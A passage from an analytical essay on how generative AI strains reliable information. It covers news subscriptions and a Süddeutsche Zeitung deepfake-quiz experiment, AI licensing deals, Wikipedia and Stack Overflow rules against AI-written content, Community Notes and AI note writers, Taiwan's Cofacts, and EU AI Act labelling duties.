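Measurements of machine-written science are less developed. The figure Williams cites for untrustworthy biomedical articles doesn't measure how many were written by AI, and companies were selling fake papers before ChatGPT. There are more direct signs of AI's influence. Williams also cites an analysis of 100 invented citations in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In October 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, announced limits on how many papers people can submit.

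Williams uses these examples to support the broader claim that AI makes it possible to enclose the scientific literature, much as landowners once enclosed common land. Commercial publishers have wanted to control the literature since Robert Maxwell built a business on scientific journals. They never fully succeeded, because researchers write the papers and are hard to control. AI removes this obstacle in two ways. A company can train a model on the whole literature and sell what the model has learned, without the researchers' agreement. And if AI can write papers many thousands of times faster than people, the company may eventually not need the researchers.

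Very little of the resulting wealth goes to the people who wrote the text. Williams contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the low billions that writers have received so far, mostly from a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and book authors.

The comparison with land fails in an important respect, because enclosing a field kept the villagers out, while people can still read a paper after a model has been trained on it. Williams accepts that, in a narrow sense, the existing literature is untouched. Unequal rewards may be unjust without making science less reliable. The argument about reliability depends on whether reviewers and editors give up because there are too many poor submissions, or whether companies stop publishing what their models discover. Williams gives examples of the strain on reviewers but doesn't measure how many have quit. So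 far, the new mathematics that AI has produced is evidence against the fear of secrecy, because other mathematicians can read it.

Noroozian and colleagues describe a sharp rise in websites that try to keep out AI companies' programs. Sites usually do this with a file listing the programs they want to exclude, but this method can't reliably distinguish an AI developer from a university researcher or a public archive. Some operators ignore the file, while more scrupulous ones comply. A medical site that blocks all such programs may protect its income, but a free AI advisor that complies can no longer read the site's corrections, and an archive may have no copy if the site closes.

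## Market and survey data on buying reliable information

Publishers can charge readers for articles, and those that block AI companies' programs can charge the companies for access. If enough people and firms pay, careful reporting could survive the loss of advertising. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model leaves out this possibility because it has no subscriptions.

### Who pays for news

In a 2026 survey, an average of 15% of people paid for digital news across the 42 countries where the question was asked. The figure comes from the University of Navarra (2026), which publishes the Spanish edition of the annual Digital News Report by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In Spain, only 9.5% paid for digital news, and 75% of respondents paid for no news, print or digital, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

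Americans pay at a similar rate, and the rate depends heavily on income. In a Pew survey of 9,482 adults in March 2025, 17% had subscribed to, donated to or become a member of a news source in the past year (Tomasik and Lipka, 2025, *Few Americans pay for news when they encounter paywalls*).

| Group of American adults | Paid for news in the past year |
|---|---|
| Highest income group | 30% |
| Lowest income group | 8% |
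| College graduates | 27% |
| High school education or less | 9% |
| Aged 65 and over | 25% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 12% |

Free alternatives keep more people from paying for news than price does. Among people who hadn't paid, 49% said the main reason was that they could find plenty of free news, 32% weren't interested enough, and only 10% found it too expensive. At a paywall, 53% of people usually look for the information elsewhere first, 32% give up and 1% pay. The survey didn't measure whether those who looked elsewhere found the same facts, or accurate ones.

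Only 8% of US adults surveyed in December 2025 said that individual Americans have a responsibility to pay for news, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Complicated Relationship With News*. Asked how news organisations should make most of their money, 45% chose advertising and 11% chose subscriptions. About seven in ten believed that news organisations were doing at least somewhat well financially, so many people may not realise when a source they use is short of money.

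### Using AI without fully trusting it

Free AI advisors compete with all these sellers. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of people in nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*, reports that 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025. That figure covers information of all kinds, not only news. People can also see AI-generated news without asking a chatbot for it. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of the news in the past week.

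Trust lags behind use, since only 12% of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by AI. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked* (Haner, 2026) reports that the share has risen since 2025, yet 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure depends on users noticing errors, and in the persuasion experiments, people often didn't notice false claims. Still, it means that many people keep using a source they know to be unreliable. Their distrust will bring in money for better information only if they also change what they buy.

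### An experiment with a newspaper's readers

The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* (SZ), a respected Munich newspaper with about 285,000 online subscribers, tested whether it does. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper. The detailed results below come from a July 2026 presentation by Campante and colleagues.

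In February and March 2025, SZ invited subscribers by email, and 1% of its website's visitors through a pop-up, to take a short picture quiz. Of the 17,199 people who took it, 94% were already subscribers. About half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-generated. The rest saw pairs of real pictures and had to say which countries they came from. People got 88% of the geography questions right but only 28% of the AI questions, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

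The AI quiz raised concern about disinformation by 0.31 standard deviations, although average concern was already close to the top of the scale. It also lowered trust in every source the researchers asked about.

| Source | Average trust, out of 3 | Effect of the AI quiz |
|---|---|---|
| SZ | 2.90 | −0.019 |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.79 | −0.023 |
| Bild (a tabloid) | 0.79 | −0.049 |
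| Instagram | 0.74 | −0.047 |
| TikTok | 0.25 | −0.020 |
| X | 0.24 | −0.031 |

These drops in trust are tiny, about 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations for each source and 0.1 for an index of all six. SZ's lead over Bild and Instagram grew slightly because trust in those two fell further.

The AI quiz slightly lowered people's trust in SZ, yet it increased their use of the newspaper. The researchers could track about 6,000 quiz-takers on SZ's website. In the first three days, the AI quiz raised daily visits by about 2.5%, but after five days the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The extra visits came from people who already read SZ heavily, while light readers' visits didn't change. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, about 3% of subscribers who had taken the AI quiz had cancelled, compared with about 4% of those who had taken the other quiz.

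Campante and colleagues estimate that the improvement in retention from the three-question quiz is worth €456,000 a year to SZ. If a reporter costs €80,000 a year, that would pay for five or six reporters.

The experiment is better evidence about keeping customers than about attracting new ones, since nearly all the participants already paid for SZ and trusted it almost as much as the scale allowed. The quiz also came from the newspaper, which may have reminded readers that SZ employs people to check pictures. A similar warning from a stranger might only have made readers suspicious. When the researchers repeated the survey on a different sample in February 2026, they found no lasting effect on concern or trust.

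A larger trial could settle some of this. Campante and colleagues (2025) registered it as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, with about 150,000 SZ subscribers. One group received an emailed article on spotting deepfake videos, another a different SZ article, and a third no email. The registration gives no results.

Readers may keep choosing a news outlet they trust without noticing whether each item deserves that trust. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, and people were bad at remembering where the picture had come from. On this evidence, a newspaper that replaced its photographers with AI would lose few readers at first.

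### What sellers can withhold

Copyright generally protects an article's wording but not its facts, so however information is sold, some of it can reach people who haven't paid.

| What is for sale | What the seller can withhold | What escapes when a buyer repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles behind a paywall | The full text and, briefly, the news itself | The main facts |
| A professional database | The archive, its index and fast updates | Single answers |
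| A licence for an AI company | Permission to use the text, and a steady supply of it | A summary for every user who asks |
| Automated access to a website | New pages | Whatever the program's owner does with its copy |

The value of speed depends on what the buyer does with the information. An investor who learns ten minutes early that a drug trial has failed can sell shares before the price drops, and loses nothing if everyone knows by evening. A family doctor who learns of a dangerous side effect has no reason to keep it secret, and an early warning service would struggle to stop her from telling colleagues who hadn't paid.

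Databases are the kind of reliable information whose benefits are hardest to pass on to people who haven't paid. Court rulings are public, for example, but law firms pay for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, because it is searchable and shows whether a later court has overturned a ruling. A lawyer can share one answer with someone who hasn't paid, but not the assurance that nothing is missing from the archive. Firms also have a strong private reason to pay, because citing an overturned ruling can lose a case. The family doctors' association is in a similar position when it buys a medical library, so it can secure this kind of information for itself more easily than any other.

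AI companies have become large buyers too. According to Digital Content Next, a publishers' trade association, OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers, and its five-year deal with News Corp is worth an estimated $250 million. Many negotiations now concern continuing access instead of past training, so AI companies are partly buying speed. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reports that Meta is paying News Corp up to $50 million a year for three years. In November 2026 Apple offered partnerships on undisclosed terms to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, according to *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* (Editor and Publisher, 2026).

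A licensed AI company's product repeats the information the company buys, and an unlicensed company may get the same facts from a free site that has restated them. The courts therefore partly determine what publishers can withhold. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of such disputes, which by November 2026 included American newspapers suing Brave Software and Canadian publishers suing Anthropic.

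Publishers without a licence deal can charge for each page a program collects. The website's server answers each request with a price and sends the page only if the program's owner has agreed to pay. Setting that price is difficult. Suppose a program collects an article once and an AI advisor uses it to answer 10,000 questions. At one cent per collection, the publisher earns one cent. By Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's estimates, 10,000 visits to the article would have earned it roughly $90 to $310 from advertising. To match that, the publisher needs either a far higher price or a payment each time the advisor uses the article, but only the AI company can count those uses.

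### The case that scarce trust pays for itself

If AI fills the shared environment with doubtful material, trustworthy sources become rarer and people should be willing to pay more for them. Campante and colleagues put this argument into a simple model in which readers want accurate news and every outlet's reports contain some error. AI adds the same amount of error to every outlet's reports, but a trustworthy outlet can remove part of it by checking.

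Suppose the variance of errors in reporting is 1 at a careful newspaper and 3 at its rival, and AI-generated content adds 2 to both. If the careful newspaper removes three quarters of that addition by checking, its variance rises to 1.5 and its rival's rises to 5. Readers are right to trust the careful newspaper less than before, because it is less accurate, but its advantage over its rival has grown from 2 to 3.5. Without checking, its variance would rise to 3 and its advantage would stay at 2, so readers would have no new reason to prefer it.

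In an extended version of the model, outlets also choose their prices and how much to spend on checking. When misinformation increases, the most trustworthy outlets can then charge more and sell more, and outlets generally invest more in being trustworthy, even without help from a government or charity.

The SZ experiment supports the prediction about sales better than the one about prices. The AI quiz kept some subscribers from leaving, but it didn't change how much people said they would pay. The estimate is precise enough that an increase of more than about 1.3% is unlikely. However, what people say they would pay is a weak guide to what they do, and SZ didn't test a higher price.

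National surveys don't show a boom in subscriptions either. The share of Americans who paid for news was 17% in March 2025 and 16% in December. Growing distrust may have raised demand while something else lowered it. For instance, a man in a Pew Research Center focus group liked many writers but couldn't pay $5 to each of 20 of them. Still, if trusted sources were already earning a lot because trust is scarce, the effect should have started to appear in these figures.

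### Reporting with few buyers

Even if the argument holds for a national newspaper, it may fail in a small town. An investigation doesn't get cheaper because it concerns fewer people. Suppose the town with the contaminated well has 10,000 adults, 16% of them pay for news, and a quarter of those subscribe to the local newspaper at $100 a year. The newspaper would have 400 subscribers and collect $40,000 a year, which might not pay for one reporter. A national newspaper with the same share of 250 million adults, at the same price, would collect $1 billion. Doubling the local newspaper's price because trust has become scarce would bring in another $40,000 at most.

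Licences do little to correct this, because AI companies pay for what is useful to their products. Davies cites the publishing consultant David Buttle, who thinks Condé Nast's product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's shopping features. A report on the town's water has no such use. Licences can also pay a flat fee, as in the agreement between Meta and the publisher People Inc., which a People Inc. executive described as a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Under a flat fee, one more investigation earns the publisher nothing extra until the contract is renewed, although a publisher that stopped investigating might then get a worse offer.

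### People who do not subscribe

If the local newspaper proves that the well is contaminated, it has to decide who can read the report. If a firm paywall limits the report to the 400 subscribers, they learn the truth, but the uninformed voters can still outvote them. If the findings spread, the whole town benefits, but 96% of adults have paid nothing towards the reporting. Even if all the doctors subscribe, they would want the report to leak.

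Tomasik and Lipka note that some outlets remove their paywalls for public emergencies or stories of public interest. The *Los Angeles Times* did so for its coverage of the January 2025 wildfires and still gained subscribers. Some people will evidently pay for reporting that others read free, as donors to Wikipedia do. But a newspaper that relies on them is no longer selling a club good. Its income depends on goodwill, which may be weaker for a story about a council budget than for one about a fire.

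People who don't pay for news aren't necessarily badly informed. SZ's readers trusted ARD and ZDF, whose news has no paywall, almost as much as SZ. The AI quiz lowered trust in the broadcasters about as much as in SZ, but only SZ gained subscription income. The loss of trust was very small and the participants were mostly SZ subscribers, so the harm to other people is uncertain. But a seller that profits from warning about fakes has little reason to consider how its warnings affect trust in free sources.

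Licensing deals between AI companies and publishers could narrow the gap in access between people who pay for news and people who don't. Someone who would never subscribe to a News Corp newspaper can ask a free chatbot what the paper reported, and the AI company still pays the publisher. That access lasts only as long as the AI company renews the contract, and it covers only the publishers the company chooses to pay.

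## Cases of groups that protect a shared source by rules

Besides buying reliable information or waiting for a law, the people who use a source can make and enforce rules for it. Elinor Ostrom found communities that had looked after fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals this way for generations. Some online communities now do the same for information.

### Ostrom's conditions when anyone can publish

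In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared shared resources that had lasted with others that had failed and identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Condition | In a fishing village | On a website where anyone can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Only registered boats may fish | Anyone can open an account in a minute |
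| Rules that suit local conditions | The season follows the fish | Each site can write its own rules |
| Users help make the rules | Fishers vote | Active contributors vote, but few readers do |
| Monitoring | Neighbours see every boat | Contributions are public, but there may be too many to read |
| Penalties that start small and grow | A warning, then a fine, then exclusion | A banned user can return under a new name |
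| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A village meeting | Online discussion, which takes volunteers' time |
| Freedom to self-govern | The state respects local rules | The site's owner may overrule its users |
| Small groups within larger ones | Villages share a regional council | Subject groups work within a larger site |

Open publishing weakens boundaries and penalties most. Overfishing depletes a fishery, but reading an encyclopedia does not deplete it. People harm an encyclopedia by what they add, so the important boundary is around what stays published. A community can let everyone read and still guard that boundary if its members can check contributions as fast as they arrive, which AI makes harder.

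Noroozian and colleagues apply Ostrom's ideas to AI companies that copy public archives. They want technical standards, backed by agreed rules and penalties, that let a site treat AI developers' programs differently from those of search engines and web archives. These measures could lower the cost of running an archive, but they wouldn't stop people from adding bad material.

### Wikipedia's rules on AI-written articles

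Deleting a Wikipedia article normally takes a week of discussion. In August 2025, editors of the English edition let administrators skip that discussion for articles that an AI had obviously written and nobody had checked. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*, the signs include leftover chatbot phrases such as "Up to my last training update", invented citations, and irrelevant citations, such as beetle research in an article on computer science.

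Until March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline only prohibited using AI to write new articles from scratch. The editors then adopted a stricter one that also covers existing articles (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Editors may still ask an AI to suggest improvements to their own writing, and may use it for translation if they follow separate guidance. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* (2026) reports that editors had agreed they needed a rule, but earlier proposals failed because they found each draft too vague or too rigid.

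Wikipedia editors can't punish someone just for writing like a chatbot. Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes the guideline as requiring "more evidence than just stylistic or linguistic signs". This protects people whose natural style resembles AI, but it also lets through AI text that someone has tidied up and given real citations, so the rules work best against careless contributors.

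The effect on accuracy is hard to measure because an AI-written article that nobody catches looks like any other. Before these rules, detectors used by Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) flagged about 5% of new English Wikipedia articles from August 2024 as AI-generated. Repeating their count would show whether that share has fallen, but not whether the articles contain fewer mistakes. A ban may also harm small editions more than the English one, since AI greatly expanded articles on Korean Wikipedia.

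### Stack Overflow's ban

Stack Overflow's volunteer moderators banned answers from ChatGPT on 5 December 2022, five days after its release. They objected that the answers were often wrong but looked right, and that people could post them faster than anyone could check them. Moderators removed such answers and suspended users who kept posting them.

In May 2023 the company that owns the site told moderators to stop relying on AI detectors, which it said wrongly flagged too many people. Many moderators went on strike in June, and the dispute ended in August after the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use. In Ostrom's terms, the community had rules and monitoring but not the freedom to govern itself.

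The ban's effect is almost impossible to separate from ChatGPT's. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posting fell relative to similar sites, but that decline includes both people who switched to ChatGPT and answers that moderators removed. Some AI text evidently got past the ban, since Kim and colleagues found that certain users' answers had become more like ChatGPT's. Other communities have still copied the approach. The Wikipedia editor Ilyas Lebleu said that Stack Overflow and German Wikipedia "paved the way" for the English edition's rule, according to a report by the technology site 404 Media that Poliverso reposted.

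### Community Notes and agreement between opponents

On the social network X, volunteers can propose a note that corrects a post or adds missing context. Other volunteers rate the note, and X shows it to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to Mohammadi et al. (2026), X adopted this "bridging" rule because contributors tended to favour notes from their own political side.

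Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, describes the main model behind the rule. It predicts how person u will rate note n, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

Here μ (mu) is a baseline, i(u) is how generous the rater is, and i(n) is how helpful the note is after allowing for viewpoint. The model uses past ratings to place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints. The last term is positive when a rater and a note are on the same side of that scale and negative when they are on opposite sides. To appear publicly, a note needs an i(n) of at least 0.40 and an f(n) between −0.5 and 0.5, and must pass further checks.

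Suppose 90 of a note's 100 raters lean one way and 10 lean the other. If 90% of the first group and 10% of the second find the note helpful, its overall approval is 82%. The model attributes much of that approval to shared viewpoint and scores the note roughly as if the two groups were the same size, which would make approval 50%.

The model also scores each note as if it already had about nine ratings of zero, which pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. If a note's real ratings average 0.6, after adjusting for who gave them, it needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. If they average 0.5, it needs 36.

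Agreement is a useful sign of accuracy but does not guarantee it. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that judged 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. But requiring agreement can also hide a true note. If views about the contaminated well became a test of political loyalty, one side might reject the doctors' correction regardless of what the laboratory had found.

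### Speed and coverage

Laprevotte reports that X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Fortune (2025) reported an average of 14 days for 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022, but these figures come from a different study and may not be comparable.

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which they fell by 62%. But Laprevotte cites evidence that about 80% of a post's engagement has usually happened by then. If a note halves the remaining 20%, it prevents only about 10% of the post's total engagement. Most posts with a proposed note also never show one. These two limits may explain why research on the programme's gradual introduction, also cited by Laprevotte, found only limited reductions in overall engagement with misinformation.

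Many notes go unpublished because too few people rate them. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met every main requirement except the 0.40 score. About a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. Applied to X's records from November 2025 to August 2026, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes, which raters graded about as highly as the notes that only X's system published. Notes that both systems published would typically have appeared less than an hour sooner under the proposed rule.

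### AI as a writer of notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside AI systems propose Community Notes, though people still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes for SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. In June 2026 the company's own AI wrote 52% of the notes shown but used only 22% of all ratings. It saves volunteers' time by predicting which notes will fail and withdrawing those that get poor early ratings.

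R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18% of AI-written notes appeared publicly, more than double the rate for human-written notes, but AI writers may choose easier posts. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a fairer test, which compared 1,614 notes by one AI with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Miller and colleagues report that the AI's notes scored above the human average after adjusting for how many people had seen them, but arrived later than the human notes.

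Miller and colleagues see AI notes as an addition to human ones, because 42% of the posts with a published note had no human proposal. Yet their figures imply that people are getting fewer notes published. If AI still wrote at least 52% of published notes in September 2026, people wrote at most 48% of a total that was 1.86 times the total before AI writers joined. That is at most about 89% of the number of notes people had published before.

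AI writers may not have caused this decline. The news site Indicator found that volunteers were already less likely to stay. Of those who wrote their first note in January 2024, 67% wrote another within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. Indicator also describes research that found requests, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after X introduced its AI advisor, Grok. Some people may have asked Grok whether a post was true instead of helping to write a note that everyone could see.

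### Taiwan's volunteers and quick official replies

In Taiwan, many rumours spread through private chats on the messaging app LINE, where fact-checkers can't see them. Volunteers from the civic technology community g0v built Cofacts to reach these chats. Someone who receives a doubtful message forwards it to a chatbot, which looks for an existing reply in a public database. If there isn't one, a volunteer can write one, and the next person to forward the same message gets an immediate answer.

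Miller and colleagues summarise a study by Zhao and Naaman, who compared Cofacts volunteers with professional fact-checkers in Taiwan. The volunteers were faster, but on common topics they tended to build on the professionals' work. X's volunteers also depend on professionals. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found that notes about documented falsehoods were twice as likely as others to cite fact-checkers. A community that replaces paid fact-checkers with volunteers may therefore lose some of the sources its volunteers need.

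Taiwan's government also tries to answer rumours within hours, with short messages and jokes that people want to share. In February 2020, shoppers emptied stores of toilet paper after a rumour that factories needed its raw material to make face masks. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, posted a cartoon of his own backside and pointed out that everyone has only one. He also explained that masks and toilet paper use different materials.

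The panic soon faded. As in a bank run, even people who didn't believe the rumour had a reason to act before everyone else did, and a joke cartoon that the whole country saw could change what people expected others to do. But shops were also restocking, and there is no comparison case without the cartoon, so nobody can say how much it contributed.

### The European Union's duty to mark AI output

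Volunteers can set rules only for their own site, but the European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer generative AI in the EU market and organisations that use it professionally.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people when they are talking to an AI | Makers of chatbots | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest | Organisations that publish them | 2 August 2026 |
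| Put machine-readable marks in AI output | Makers of systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Put machine-readable marks in AI output | Makers of systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave existing systems the extra four months. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that content from before 2 August needs no label, and that national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

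A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, DeepSeek and Midjourney were not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law in the EU and show that their own methods are adequate.

The duty to label text has a large exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. This makes sense for a newspaper that uses AI for a first draft, but an organisation that publishes misleading articles could also avoid the label by having an employee approve each one.

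The law also does not fund reporting. In *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, a background paper for a group of governments, Şimşek argues that no single measure will be enough. The paper's other options include subsidies, levies, and requirements for AI products to link to news sources.

### Provenance records on cameras and platforms

The EU requires marks on synthetic content but doesn't require cameras to sign genuine pictures. Manufacturers have begun signing them voluntarily, mostly with a shared standard called Content Credentials. Leica sold the first camera with it in 2023, and in 2025 Google's Pixel 10 phones began attaching Content Credentials to every photo from their camera app.

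A record of a picture's origin helps the public only if it is still attached when people see the picture. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. Platforms may have improved since then. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents signing the code as a continuation of the approach to labelling AI-generated content that Meta announced in February 2024.

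The system also needs someone to withdraw trust when a signer fails. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign an image it hadn't taken. Nikon suspended its signing service and cancelled the certificates it had issued. This stopped the abuse but also removed the protection from photographers who had done nothing wrong.

### Judging rules without a comparison group

Cases like these can show that a rule is workable, but they seldom show how much difference it makes. They also tend to make rules look more effective than they are, because researchers mostly study communities that survived. A small forum whose moderators gave up because there were too many AI posts leaves few records and attracts little research.

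The evidence is strongest for Community Notes, partly because X publishes its data. Researchers can compare posts before and after a note appears, and human and AI notes on the same post. If Wikipedia's language editions adopt similar rules at different times, researchers could also compare them, using the method that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues applied to Stack Overflow.

From August to December 2026, the AI Act required only new systems to mark their output, which allowed a brief comparison with older ones. A difference between the two groups would be weak evidence of the law's effect, because new systems differ from old ones in other ways and some older systems already marked their output.

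### Objections to collective rules

All the community cases depend on unpaid work. The non-profit ISD-US said, in comments that the Oversight Board (2025) published, that many notes get few or no ratings and that contributors rarely see their efforts make a difference. AI can write more notes, but each one still needs human raters. If AI also rated them, the notes would no longer show that people who usually disagree had agreed.

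People can also evade or abuse the rules. Anyone can delete a leftover chatbot phrase before posting an article on Wikipedia. On Community Notes, simulations cited by Laprevotte suggest that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they target. Accounts could also pretend to hold opposing views and then agree with each other. Rules that catch only careless people still reduce the volunteers' workload, but they offer less protection against someone like the well's owner, who has money and a reason to keep trying.

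A small group may end up controlling a shared source. Just over 40 editors took part in the discussion that changed the rules for all of English Wikipedia. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible Community Notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. SpaceXAI now runs the platform, the rating system and the most productive note writer, which is an AI. Outsiders can at least check for favouritism, because SpaceXAI has published the code for the rating system and the writer, and its writer faces the same limits as other AI writers.

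Rules against falsehood can also restrict legitimate speech. Taiwan's police can seek fines against people who spread rumours that disturb public order, a power that a less tolerant government could use against critics. Meta has its own version of Community Notes in the United States, where it has published only about 6% of proposed notes. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, warned in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* against introducing the system in some repressive countries and during some elections and conflicts. A government with enough loyal accounts might use the notes to discredit accurate reporting.

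### Who benefits from the work

Ostrom's fishers could keep outsiders away and enjoy the larger catch themselves. The online communities give most of their benefits away.

| Case | Who does most of the work | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Volunteer editors | All readers, and AI companies that train on the articles |
| Stack Overflow | Volunteer moderators and writers | Anyone who searches the site, and AI companies |
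| Community Notes | Volunteer raters, with human and AI writers | Everyone who sees the post on X |
| Cofacts | Volunteers | Anyone who forwards a message or uses the database |
| EU marking rules | AI companies and publishers | People in the EU, and others wherever the marks survive |

Even material meant only for members can spread outside the group. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that wrongly said a video of a protest in Boston was from 2017. Only certain users could see the draft, and X never approved it. Screenshots spread anyway, and a United States senator repeated the false claim.

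The doctors' association could run a closed forum that protects only its members. The forum would meet Ostrom's conditions more easily than Wikipedia does, because the association knows who its members are, can check their medical licences, and can expel anyone who posts AI-written case reports. But voters would never see the forum, so the doctors would also have to work in public, for example by improving Wikipedia's article on the town or writing notes under the owner's posts. In both places, other people decide what stays up.
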